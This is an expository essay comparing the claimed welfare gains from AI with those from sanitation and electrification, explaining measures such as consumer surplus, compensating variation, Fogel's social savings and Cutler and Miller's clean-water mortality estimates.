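# Measuring the welfare gains from AI against those from sanitation and electrification

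## The claim that AI will outdo clean water and electricity, and the ideas needed to test it

Economists and historians often rank sanitation and electrification among the changes that did most to raise living standards after the mid-nineteenth century. Sanitation here means sewers and treated, piped drinking water, and electrification means the spread of electric power to homes, farms and workplaces. Several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now expect AI to bring changes at least as large. Their forecasts are at least partly about welfare gains, meaning how much better off people are with a technology than they would have been without it, whether or not money changes hands. Economists have several ways of estimating such gains, and most can be applied to both water mains and chatbots, though not equally well.

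### What the leaders of AI companies expect

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Around 2018, at a show hosted by the journalists Ari Melber and Kara Swisher, he called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". Computing reported the remark in *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound"*, and its reporter wondered whether Pichai took the necessities of life for granted. Pichai repeated the comparison five years later, and Prakash (2023) noted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* that it was not new.

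In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai whether AI might come to multiply productivity more than any other invention, including electricity and farming. Pichai stood by the comparison, arguing that AI is improving quickly, has no ceiling in sight, and can speed up invention itself, including the invention of better AI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Pichai also said that such rankings are difficult because people who have never lived without electricity cannot easily feel what it replaced, and recalled thinking for a while after an operation that anesthesia was the greatest invention of all. His wording was milder at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) spoke of "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes", a period that includes the internet and the smartphone but not the arrival of electric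 light, and added that a good outcome was "neither guaranteed nor automatic".

Demis Hassabis, who runs the research company Google DeepMind, has made a numerical forecast of the effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, from July 2026, he likened AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and guessed at an effect of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". In a podcast interview that April, which The Decoder covered in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he had explained the second factor as a decade in place of a century. Together, the two factors imply a hundred times as much change per year. Hassabis does not say what quantity he means, which might be output per person, years of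 life or something else, and the forecast is hard to check until someone specifies it. The forecast also concerns a system that did not exist when he spoke. He saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and listed continuous learning and long-term planning among the advances still missing.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published forecasts specific enough to test. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Such a system might deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within that period. The results he lists include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease,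 a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei's argument for these figures starts from the observation that very few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He counts perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and credits them together with more than half of all progress. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. This suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time, and that AI could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because cells and animals take time to grow. The forecast for lifespan has weaker support. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth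 century, but he grants that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, largely in childhood. Clean water prevented some of those deaths. Slowing aging in adults is a different problem, so success in preventing early deaths is weak evidence that it can be solved.

Amodei is less confident about incomes. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries "a dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that growth rate, the roughly $2,000 per person he gives for the region would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, the upper end of his range.

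Amodei restated the health forecast twice in 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, names biomedicine as the likely source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. It warns that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory pipelines, and so calls for regulatory reform. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, says that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", now counted from the time of writing. At today's pace of approval, a drug that entered the pipeline that month would use up most of that window. The September essay mainly argues for slowing AI development, on the grounds that the risks are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

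### Those who expect less, or expect it later

None of these forecasts uses running water or toilets as a benchmark. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, brought running water into the argument. He holds that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century raised living standards more than computers have. His 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* includes a thought experiment, quoted in full by Kevin Kelly on the blog The Technium. Under option A, people keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop with access to Amazon, but may use nothing invented since. Under option B, they get everything from the following decade, up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but must haul water into the house, carry the waste out and use an outhouse even on rainy nights. According to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*,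 Gordon had put the question to audiences at speeches before publishing it. Wei notes in *Economic returns from the internet* that Gordon assumes option A is the obvious choice.

The question is a good one because it ignores prices. A household's water bill is small, yet hardly anyone would give up running water for a tablet. But under option B people lose all running water, while under option A they lose only ten years of improvement in electronics and keep the laptop and the internet. A fairer question would compare all of plumbing with all of computing, or a decade of progress in each. The question also predates modern chatbots. If it were asked again with AI tools in place of the iPad, most people would probably still choose running water. But that answer would cover only the AI tools people use now, and the forecasts rest mainly on future discoveries, such as a cancer drug that AI helps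 to find in 2032.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that AI will spread through the economy quickly. In July 2025, at the World Bank's development economics conference, *ABCDE 2025* (2025), Narayanan presented the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, written with Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan divides the development and spread of a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and makes further inventions possible, into stages. For AI, the stages are better models, products built on those models, early users learning to work with the products, and the slow adaptation of firms, laws and habits. Each stage can only go so fast. One early AI agent was good at ordering food but sent it to the wrong address, and a product that misdirects a customer's money one time in ten is worthless, even if it demonstrates well. Narayanan also gave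 little weight to a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, because the figure includes people who use it as little as once a week, for example to write a limerick. Factories took decades to profit from electric power because owners had to rearrange the production line around it, and Narayanan expects AI to take a similar time to spread through the economy.

Narayanan said in the talk that the unusual run of fast gains in AI models had already ended. That claim has not held up, as Amodei reported fourteen months later that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. But Narayanan insisted at the time that the argument about diffusion does not depend on it, because people and organizations change at their own pace whatever the models can do. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), by senior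 staff at Google, had made a similar case. It treats AI as a likely general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity, and cautions that putting such a technology to use "isn't like flipping a light switch" and takes decades of further invention and investment. Others doubt the size of the gains as well as their speed. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, forecast a productivity gain below 1 percent over ten years.

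Amodei, like Narayanan, expects obstacles to slow progress, including slow experiments, missing data, the law and people's reluctance to change their habits. They disagree about how long these obstacles will last. Amodei thinks that intelligence will increasingly overcome them, and that medicine is a favorable case because doctors and patients generally take up a drug once it exists. Narayanan's best examples come from offices and factories, where gains come only after work is reorganized. Both could be right if gains come quickly in health and slowly in output. A technology that spreads slowly can still have large effects, as electrification did, and it counts as one of the largest changes in the record. But delay reduces welfare, because a cure that arrives in 2050 instead of 2035 is too late for everyone who dies of the disease in between.

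### Capability, output and welfare

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing claims about capability, output and welfare. Capability is what a system can do, such as pass a bar exam or design a protein. Output is how much the economy produces. Welfare is how well and how long people live. Fridman asked Pichai about productivity, which is a question of output, and Pichai answered that AI would be more "profound", which could mean any of the three. Amodei's essay moves from a capability (a "country of geniuses in a datacenter") to output (20 percent growth) and to welfare (people not dying of cancer), with a separate argument at each step.

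Claims about AI's capability, its effect on output and its effect on welfare each need separate evidence. Narayanan's bar exam example shows the gap between capability and output. Lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, so a model that passes may add little to the work of a law firm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the same mistake about a decade ago when he predicted that software would make radiologists obsolete. Radiologists adopted the software eagerly, but demand for them has since grown. Output is also an incomplete measure of welfare. Ben-Ishai and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could raise world output by 7 percent, but that figure does not show who would receive the extra output or whether anyone would live longer. When clean water prevents a child's death from typhoid, the gain in welfare is enormous,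 but it adds nothing to production for years.

### What sanitation and electrification changed

Before piped water, someone in each household, usually a woman or a child, fetched water from a well, pump or river and later carried the dirty water out. Privies and cesspools leaked into the wells, spreading cholera, typhoid and dysentery between families. Treated water and sewers ended the carrying and cut that route of infection. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Pichai described a drought during his childhood in Chennai, when trucks brought about eight buckets of water per household and he and his brother queued for them. The World Health Organization and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that in 2024, 2.1 billion people still lacked safely managed drinking water, meaning clean water available at home when needed, and 3.4 billion lacked a toilet whose waste is safely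 treated or disposed of.

Households first used electricity for lighting. Bulbs replaced kerosene lamps and candles, which gave a dim light, dirtied the air and started fires. Over several decades, households added irons that did not need a hot stove, then refrigerators, washing machines, radios and pumps that brought running water to many farms. Factory owners replaced the single steam engine and its overhead shafts with a motor on each machine. The World Bank and its partner agencies counted about 666 million people without electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. AI may help to reach them. In New Delhi, Pichai mentioned that Uganda's government uses AI and satellite images to choose areas for electrification. In such a case, part of AI's welfare gain is an earlier connection to the grid.

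### How economists measure a welfare gain

Economists often begin with consumer surplus, the value that users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. If a household would pay up to $90 a month for piped water and its bill is $30, its surplus is $60. Someone who compared only bills would conclude that water matters less than a more expensive phone contract. Surplus is large when a good is cheap and hard to do without, and it can also be large for a free digital service.

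To find the $90, a researcher has to learn what people would give up, which can be measured in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to go without a good they already have. A villager who lives on $100 a month might offer only $15 a month for a tap, because they need the rest for food. A city dweller on the tenth floor might refuse $500 to go without their tap for a month. Income explains part of that gap, but the city dweller has also built daily routines around the tap, and people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains.

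Researchers who study free digital goods mostly ask how much people would need to be paid to give a good up, known as their willingness to accept (WTA). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains in *What is generative AI worth?* why the answer directly measures consumer surplus. Suppose someone spends $40 a month on coffee that is worth $100 to them. If they gave it up, they would save the $40, so they would need only $60 in compensation, which equals their surplus. The lab used this method to estimate the American surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026.

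For something as large as electrification, economists use stricter versions of the two questions. Compensating variation is the income that could be taken from people who have a new good before they are no better off than without it. Equivalent variation is the extra income that people without the good would need to be as well off as if they had it. Take a family that lives on $20,000 a year, and suppose that having electricity is as good as having 25 percent more to spend. Without power, the family would need another $5,000 to be as well off, so the equivalent variation is $5,000. With power, the family could lose $4,000 and break even, because $16,000 and electricity is as good as $20,000 and none. In general, if a technology is as good as multiplying income *y* by a factor *k*, then

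equivalent variation = (*k* − 1) × *y*

compensating variation = (1 − 1/*k*) × *y*

Equivalent variation and compensating variation are nearly equal for small improvements but differ widely for very large ones. For a family with an income of $20,000, a technology as good as a tenfold rise in income has an equivalent variation of $180,000 and a compensating variation of $18,000. Compensating variation can't exceed 100 percent of income, because a family can't give up more than it has, while equivalent variation has no upper limit. This limit matters for any claim that AI will be worth ten times as much as an earlier technology. If electricity's compensating variation was 20 percent of income, AI's can't be ten times as large, because that would be 200 percent of income.

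Economists use other tools to value longer lives, including the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL describes how people treat small risks to themselves, not a price for which anyone would agree to die. Because it depends on what people can afford, it is lower in poor countries and was lower in the past.

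Health researchers often count disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) instead of money. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of full health counts as 2 DALYs. The death of a five-year-old who could have expected 80 more years counts as 80, and the death of an 80-year-old with five years left counts as 5. A single VSL for everyone would weigh both deaths equally, whereas DALYs give the child's death sixteen times the weight. The choice of measure affects the comparison with AI because dirty water killed many small children, while cancer kills mostly older adults.

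Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, is a poor substitute for all these, though it is the figure people quote most often. Suppose a town spends $1 million a year on nursing and burying typhoid victims, and a waterworks that costs $400,000 a year to run ends the disease. Recorded spending falls by $600,000 a year until the townspeople find other uses for the money, although everyone is better off and some people are alive who would have died. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that GDP omits unpaid work at home, which included most water carrying, and that repairs after accidents and natural disasters can raise it.

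Economists can compare results from these different methods by restating each as a consumption-equivalent gain, the percentage rise in yearly consumption that would be worth as much. The family with electricity gained 25 percent. For a person who consumes $40,000 a year, a surplus of $60 a month is worth 1.8 percent. For the same person, removing a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, at a VSL of $10 million, is worth $1,000, or 2.5 percent, and half an hour a day freed from chores, at $10 an hour, is worth about 4.6 percent. Converting DALYs to this measure requires putting a money value on a healthy year, which is contested.

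Percentages suit a comparison across a century and across countries because the same sum matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A gain of $500 is a quarter of a year's consumption for someone who lives on $2,000 a year and less than 1 percent for someone who lives on $75,000. Measuring gains in dollars would therefore favor technologies that reach richer people, including AI, which has arrived in a far richer world than the first waterworks did. Converting gains to percentages does not prevent double counting. A household that says what it would pay for a tap is probably already considering the hours it would otherwise spend carrying water, so adding a separate value for those hours would count them twice.

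## Fixing what is compared with what

Before collecting any numbers, an assessor has to decide which people, dates and costs to compare, and what to assume people would have done without each technology. These choices can determine which technology appears to have produced the larger welfare gain.

### Five choices that can reverse the answer

An assessor must choose whose welfare to count, at what date, as a total or per person, for one year or for many, and before or after costs. The table below uses invented figures for two technologies in the same country. The older one arrived when the population was 50 million, and the newer one, now in its fifth year, arrived when it was 300 million. The newer technology has the larger gain in the top row. Each later row changes one choice from the top row, and in every case the older technology has the larger gain.

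| What the assessor counts | Older technology | Newer technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in one country, in year five, before costs | $6 billion | $21 billion |
| The whole world instead of one country | $30 billion | $25 billion |
| The present year instead of year five | $500 billion | $21 billion |
| Gain per person instead of the total | $120 | $70 |
| All years to date instead of one year | $15,000 billion | $45 billion |
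| Gain after costs instead of before | $5 billion | $3 billion |

The choice of population greatly affects the estimated gains from the British cotton industry. During the industrial revolution, British mills exported about half of their output, and the price of cotton goods relative to other goods fell by more than four-fifths between 1770 and 1841, so foreign customers received much of the benefit. The economic historian Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, cites a calculation that the industry's growth was worth a little over 11 percent of British income in 1841. The figure would have been 25 percent without deducting the gains that went abroad through lower prices. The leaders of AI companies make claims about human welfare, so the right population for testing those claims is the whole world.

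The choice of date can also distort a comparison. One study put the value of all steam engines in Britain in 1800 at about 0.2 percent of national income, while another put the value of turnpikes, or toll roads, in 1815 at at least 1.65 percent. The economic historian Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, considers both studies careful but doubts that toll roads were eight times as important as steam. In 1800 steam was at an early stage, without railways or steamships. Comparing AI with electricity in 2026 would be unfair to AI for the same reason, since electric utilities have had more than 140 years to grow. Comparing the two at the same age would favor AI, because it reached its first users over networks and devices they already had. Leunig recommends estimates for a range of dates, which would show whether and when one technology overtook another.

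The choice between totals and averages matters most when a technology changes the number of people. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimated how much lower American productivity, measured as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, would have been in 1890 without railroads. With the same population, the loss would have been 5.5 percent. When they instead assumed that fewer immigrants would have come, leaving the remaining workers as well off as they actually were, the loss rose to 27 percent. The larger figure therefore reflects a smaller American economy rather than lower living standards.

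A cumulative total favors the older technology, and on that basis AI could not catch up with electricity for decades. A yearly figure avoids this problem. Deducting costs counts against any technology still under construction, because the builders pay first and the users benefit later. American railroads had absorbed $8 billion of capital by 1890, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that society's yearly return was 48 percent of that sum. The railroads kept only 7 percent of that return, so their profits left out nearly all of the gain. For the claim about AI, the most suitable measure is the yearly gain per person worldwide, after costs, with the technologies compared at the same age, for several ages.

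### Fogel's social savings

Any estimate of a welfare gain also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology, including the substitutes people would have used. The economic historian Robert Fogel developed a way to cost those substitutes in the early 1960s, while testing a claim much like the one about AI. Many historians believed that railroads had transformed the American economy, and one, Walt Rostow, called them "decisive" for its growth.

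Fogel pointed out that wide use does not prove high value. If railroads had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, they would have taken all the traffic and left the country hardly any richer. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013) sums up Fogel's lesson for any new technology as "What is it substituting for?" The number of people who use a chatbot is likewise weak evidence of its value.

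To answer it, Fogel took the work that railroads did in one year and found what it cost. He then estimated the cost of doing the same work by the next best means, and subtracted. He called the difference the social saving:

social saving = (unit cost by the next best means − unit cost with the technology) × quantity

If a million people each buy something for $8 that would otherwise have cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

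Fogel applied this to freight carried in 1890. For farm goods that traveled between regions, he found that the railroads saved more than a third of national income if the alternative was horse-drawn wagons, but only about 1 percent if it was canals and rivers. The railroads and their traffic were the same in both calculations. Later estimates for other countries partly fit this pattern. Leunig reports savings of roughly 20 to 40 percent of national income for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, compared with about 4 percent for British freight. But the figures for Russia and China were low too, and the researchers used different methods, which makes such comparisons unreliable.

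The saving on local shipments was harder to estimate because many farms were far from water. Sending their crops by wagon would have cost more than the crops were worth, so without railroads nobody would have farmed that land. Fogel therefore made two estimates. In one he kept every shipment. In the other he let remote farms close, assumed better roads and added 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles, whose routes he planned from detailed maps. With these adjustments, the saving on local farm shipments fell to as little as 0.8 percent of national output. Even with every shipment kept, his total for all freight was no more than 4.7 percent, and he concluded that railroads had not been decisive.

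### Objections to the method, and Fogel's replies

Several critics thought Fogel had underestimated the cost of canals. Peter McClelland pointed out that canals might have become more expensive to run or build if they had also carried the railroads' traffic. Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) that doubling the construction cost of his extra canals would raise the saving on farm goods only from 1.8 to 1.9 percent of national output.

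A later version of this objection is harder to answer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) describes Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz's argument that competition from railroads had made water transport cheaper. Dockworkers' unions controlled places such as New Orleans, where cargo had to change vessels, and could charge high rates and insist on slow methods. Railroads gave shippers a way around these ports, so water rates in 1890 were lower than they would have been without railroads. Fogel had argued in 1979 that monopoly prices mainly move money from one group to another, which is true of high rates but not of slow work. Holmes and Schmitz expected the corrected figure to be much larger than 5 percent but did not calculate it.

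Paul David objected that Fogel had counted only savings on transport. Cheap freight also let manufacturers sell to distant customers and grow, which could lower their costs. David suggested that such benefits might be ten times the social saving, though he gave no examples. Fogel answered that the best case he could find, large-scale steelmaking by the Bessemer process, added just 0.06 percent of national output. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later found a much larger effect by studying manufacturing county by county. Many counties produced too little because of problems such as scarce credit, and better access to markets led them to expand. Losing that expansion accounts for the 5.5 percent loss in their estimate. They add 2.7 percent for higher transport costs, a figure they take from Fogel, which makes the total loss about three times that figure. They also found that Fogel's extra canals would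 have made up for only a small share of the loss.

Fogel meant his figures as upper limits. They may be upper limits on the savings on transport, but they are not upper limits on the whole gain in welfare, because a technology that many other industries rely on can be worth much more than the cost of replacing it. Electricity is such a technology, and AI may become one.

### Gas lamps, steam engines, wells and boiling

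For electricity, the next best alternative depended on the place and the task. A city household could have kept its gas lamps, and a farm its kerosene lamps. A factory owner could have kept a steam engine, which worked quite well in a large mill but made little sense in a small workshop. The gain from electricity was therefore probably larger for farms and workshops than for city homes and big mills. An assessor should also allow for improvements in the alternatives, such as better gas lamps than those of 1880, just as Fogel's study of railroads allowed for canals that nobody had built.

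The social saving formula also overstates the gain from electric light, a problem that J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton noticed in the case of rail passengers. Suppose a household buys 20 units of gaslight a year at $1 each. Electricity cuts the price to 10 cents, and the household buys 200 units, still spending $20. The social saving is 200 × $0.90, or $180. But the household would not have bought 200 units at $1, because it chose to buy only 20 at that price. It saves $18 on those 20 units, which understates its gain because the extra light is worth something too. If the household would spend $20 on light at any price in between, its consumer surplus rises by $20 × ln 10, or about $46. That is roughly a quarter of the social saving, the same ratio that Leunig calculates for a tenfold fall in price.

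Fogel accepted this criticism in 1979. For railroads the correction was modest, cutting his estimate of the saving on farm goods by 28 percent, but it matters far more when prices fall steeply. Valuing a chatbot's output at a copywriter's rate per word repeats the mistake on a much larger scale, because most users would never have hired a copywriter.

The formula can also understate a gain. Crafts notes that it treats a new technology as a cheaper version of an old one, whereas train passengers got speeds that no coach could offer at any price. Radio was an even clearer case, because a household without electricity could go to a concert or read a newspaper but could not hear a distant event as it happened.

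The value of clean water depends heavily on whether we compare it with what people could have done without it or with what they would have done. Suppose a family draws 300 liters a day from its taps. No family would carry that much from a well and boil it, since this would take most of the day. It might carry 60 liters and boil the 10 that it drinks. Compared with that, clean water saves the family some labor and fuel. But few families had any reason to boil their water before doctors accepted, in the late nineteenth century, that germs cause disease. Most would have drunk straight from the well and sometimes fallen ill. Even a family that boiled its water could catch typhoid from a neighbor who did not.

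A counterfactual is what people would actually have done without the technology, so the assessor should use that as the baseline. The gain from clean water then includes the illnesses and deaths it prevented. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, used a search engine or had no advice at all, and the value of the chatbot's answer is different in each case.

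### When an invention would have come anyway

Sometimes the alternative to having a technology now is having it later. Suppose a city builds a water filtration plant in 1900 that it would otherwise have built in 1912, and that the plant is worth $2 million a year to its residents. From 1912 onward, the residents have filtered water in either case. The decision to build early was therefore worth 12 years of benefits, or $24 million:

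value of earlier arrival = yearly gain × years by which it came earlier

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, derives a similar formula for progress as a whole. In his version, the yearly gain is the value of a year at the end of the period minus the value of a year now. The result does not depend on how fast a technology spreads, provided it would have spread at the same pace if it had started later. With the sign reversed, the formula gives the loss from a delay. It does not discount later benefits, a practice Ord rejects when measuring welfare rather than money.

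The number of years is hard to estimate. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies of how often two groups of researchers make the same discovery at about the same time. At the high end, the studies suggest a 2 to 3 percent chance that someone else will publish a given idea in any one year. If that chance stayed constant, there would be a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else would publish the idea within 20 years, and the average wait would be 33 to 50 years. Some ideas do take that long. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before learning, as the Cold War ended, that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

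Clancy found that rediscovery is more common for ideas that people expect to be important. Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia can all claim to have invented the light bulb. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), the writer Brian Potter explains that once people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it for light, motion and signals. Without Edison, a practical bulb would probably have arrived a few years later at most.

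A fair comparison between AI and electricity removes the whole technology in both cases. If an assessor credits electricity only with the few years by which Edison brought it forward, but credits AI with everything people would lose if nobody ever built it, the comparison will heavily favor AI. It would be just as unfair to credit electricity with everything people would lose without it, but AI only with the time by which one company brought it forward. That is probably a year or two, since other companies would have built similar systems. The formula for delay still applies to what people achieve with the technology. If AI finds a drug in 2032 that chemists would have found in 2045, AI gets credit for 13 years of the drug's benefits.

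### Why the values of complements do not add up

Two technologies are complements if each is worth more when people also have the other. Clean water and sewers, for example, were complements in Boston. AI and electricity are an extreme case because AI cannot run without electric power, so imagining the present world without electricity means imagining it without AI too.

Suppose that electricity alone is worth 20 units of welfare a year, AI alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 30. Taking away AI lowers welfare by 10 units, and taking away electricity lowers it by all 30. These two losses add up to 40, although the technologies together provide only 30, because both losses include the 10 units that AI adds.

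Substitutes cause the opposite error. By Fogel's figures, the United States of 1890 could have lost its railroads at a modest cost because it had canals. Losing only the canals would presumably also have cost little, since the railroads could have carried the freight. Losing both would have left the country with wagons and cost far more than the two separate losses combined.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint total among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. If electricity comes first, it adds 20 units and AI then adds 10. If AI comes first, it adds nothing and electricity then adds 30. The Shapley value of electricity is the average of 20 and 30, which is 25, and that of AI is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. Together they make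 30, so nothing is counted twice.

But the Shapley value cannot settle whether AI will do more for welfare than electricity. If electricity alone is worth *e* and the two together are worth *t*, then

Shapley value of electricity = (*t* + *e*) / 2

Shapley value of AI = (*t* − *e*) / 2

Electricity's share is always larger than AI's by *e*, however valuable AI becomes. If AI raised the total from 30 units to 1,020, electricity would receive 520 and AI 500. The rule gives electricity half the credit for everything AI does, which may be reasonable for sharing praise but means AI can never receive the larger share.

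A better approach for this purpose is to value the technologies in the order they arrived. Electricity then gets credit for what it added to a world of gas lamps and steam engines, and AI for what it adds to a world that already has electricity. These values also sum to the total, and either technology can have the larger one. In the example, electricity added 20 units and AI has added 10, so AI would have to double its contribution to match electricity's.

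## Counting the deaths that sanitation and electricity prevented

Researchers cannot observe prevented deaths directly, so they infer the number from places that got clean water or electricity earlier than others. Their usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in death rates in places that adopted the technology with the change over the same years in places that had not yet adopted it. Suppose one city starts filtering its water in 1909, and its death rate falls from 18 to 15 per 1,000 people over five years, while the rate in a similar city without filters falls from 18 to 17. The estimated effect of the filters is the difference between the two declines, or 2 deaths per 1,000 people. This estimate is right only if the two cities' death rates would have fallen by the same amount without filters.

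### Thirteen American cities

American death rates fell by 40 percent between 1900 and 1940, and life expectancy at birth rose from 47 to 63 years. Nearly all of the decline in mortality came from fewer deaths from infectious disease. *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller 2004, published in *Demography* in 2005) estimates how much of the decline in 13 large cities was due to clean water.

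These cities already had piped water in 1900, but much of it was filthy. Their sewers emptied into the same rivers and lakes that supplied the waterworks, sometimes upstream of the intake. Filtration plants passed the water through beds of sand, where a sticky surface film caught most of the bacteria. From 1908 cities could also add chlorine, which was much cheaper. The study therefore measures the gain from cleaning tap water, not the gain from replacing wells and privies with taps and sewers. Part of the filters' benefit came from undoing harm that the sewers had caused.

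Cutler and Miller took yearly deaths by city, age and cause from Census Bureau reports for 1900 to 1936. They stopped in 1936 because the bureau then changed its data series and major antibiotics arrived soon afterward. They took the dates of filtration and chlorination from engineering journals. They dated each change to the year when most of a city's people first received the treated water, and left out cities whose dates they could not find in print.

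Cutler and Miller argue that local politics made the timing of filtration close to arbitrary. This matters because if cities had built filters when deaths were unusually high, deaths might have fallen anyway. Experiments in Massachusetts that began in 1887 had shown that filters removed bacteria. Philadelphia's council approved a trial plant in 1892, during a cholera outbreak in Europe, and dropped it when the outbreak passed. In 1898 the council was about to accept a private company's plan when a junior member announced that he and others had been offered bribes to vote for it. A bill for a city-owned system then died in a committee that became known as "the typhoid thirteen". Large parts of Philadelphia got filtered water only late in the following decade.

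The equation they fitted relates the death rate *m* in each city and year to the treatment of its water:

ln *m* = β₁ × filter + β₂ × chlorine + β₃ × (filter × chlorine) + controls

"Filter" equals 1 in years when the city filtered its water and 0 in other years, and "chlorine" is defined the same way. The third term accounts for overlap between the two, because filtered water has fewer microbes left for chlorine to kill. The controls include a separate level and trend for each city, a separate level for each year, the makeup of the population and the city's death rates in earlier years. The β coefficients therefore measure how far a city's mortality departed from its own trend once it treated its water.

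For deaths at all ages, the three coefficients were −0.16, −0.02 and 0.05, for a combined effect of −0.13. The combined effect was −0.46 for infants under one and −0.50 for children aged one to four. As a check, Cutler and Miller ran the same equation for cancer and diabetes, which clean water should not affect, and found no significant change in either.

In another check, Cutler and Miller found that in the five years before a city began filtering its water, its total death rate was already about 9 percent below its expected path, and its infant death rate about 16 percent below. They suggest that some plants opened in stages, so that part of the population benefited early, and they point to a sharp drop in the year filtration began. Their explanation may be right, but death rates would also have fallen early if these cities were becoming healthier for some other reason.

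### From a coefficient to a share of the decline

Mortality in the 13 cities fell by 30 percent between 1900 and 1936. Cutler and Miller read the coefficient of −0.13 as a 13 percent reduction, divided 13 by 30, and concluded that clean water accounted for 43 percent of the decline. The often-repeated claim that clean water explains nearly half of the fall in deaths comes from this division.

The economist Claudia Goldin noticed a mistake in it. When an equation predicts the logarithm of a death rate, its coefficients are only approximately percentages, and the approximation gets worse as they get larger. The exact formula is

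percentage change = (*e*^β − 1) × 100

When the outcome is measured in logarithms, a coefficient of −0.13 means a fall of 12.2 percent, which is close to 13, but a coefficient of −0.50 means a fall of 39 percent, not 50. In *Erratum*, Cutler and Miller recalculated the shares and also gave a version in logarithms.

| | Deaths at all ages | Infants under one | Children aged one to four |
|---|---|---|---|
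| Coefficient for clean water | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Exact fall due to clean water | 12% | 37% | 39% |
| Total fall, 1900–1936 | 30% | 62% | 81% |
| Clean water's share, as first published | 43% | 74% | 61% |
| Clean water's share, corrected | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Clean water's share of the fall in logs | 36% | 47% | 30% |

The corrected shares are still hard to compare with those of other causes, because they do not add up to 100 percent. Child mortality ended 81 percent below its starting level. If clean water cut it by 39 percent, other causes must have cut the remaining 61 percent to 19 percent, a fall of 69 percent. Clean water's share of the decline is then 39/81, or 48 percent, and the share of other causes is 69/81, or 85 percent, for a total of 133 percent. Shares of the fall in the logarithm of mortality do add up to 100 percent, and clean water's share of that fall is 30 percent.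 An assessor who wants to rank clean water against vaccines, better food or electricity should use the logarithmic shares.

### The dispute over the data

Cities often introduced several health measures within a few years of one another, so it is easy to credit one with another's effects. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, therefore studied filtration, chlorination, sewage treatment and clean-milk rules together, in 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They found that filtration lowered infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent, but could not detect an effect from the other measures. Infant mortality fell by 62 percent in Cutler and Miller's cities, so filtration's effect would be slightly less than a fifth of that decline.

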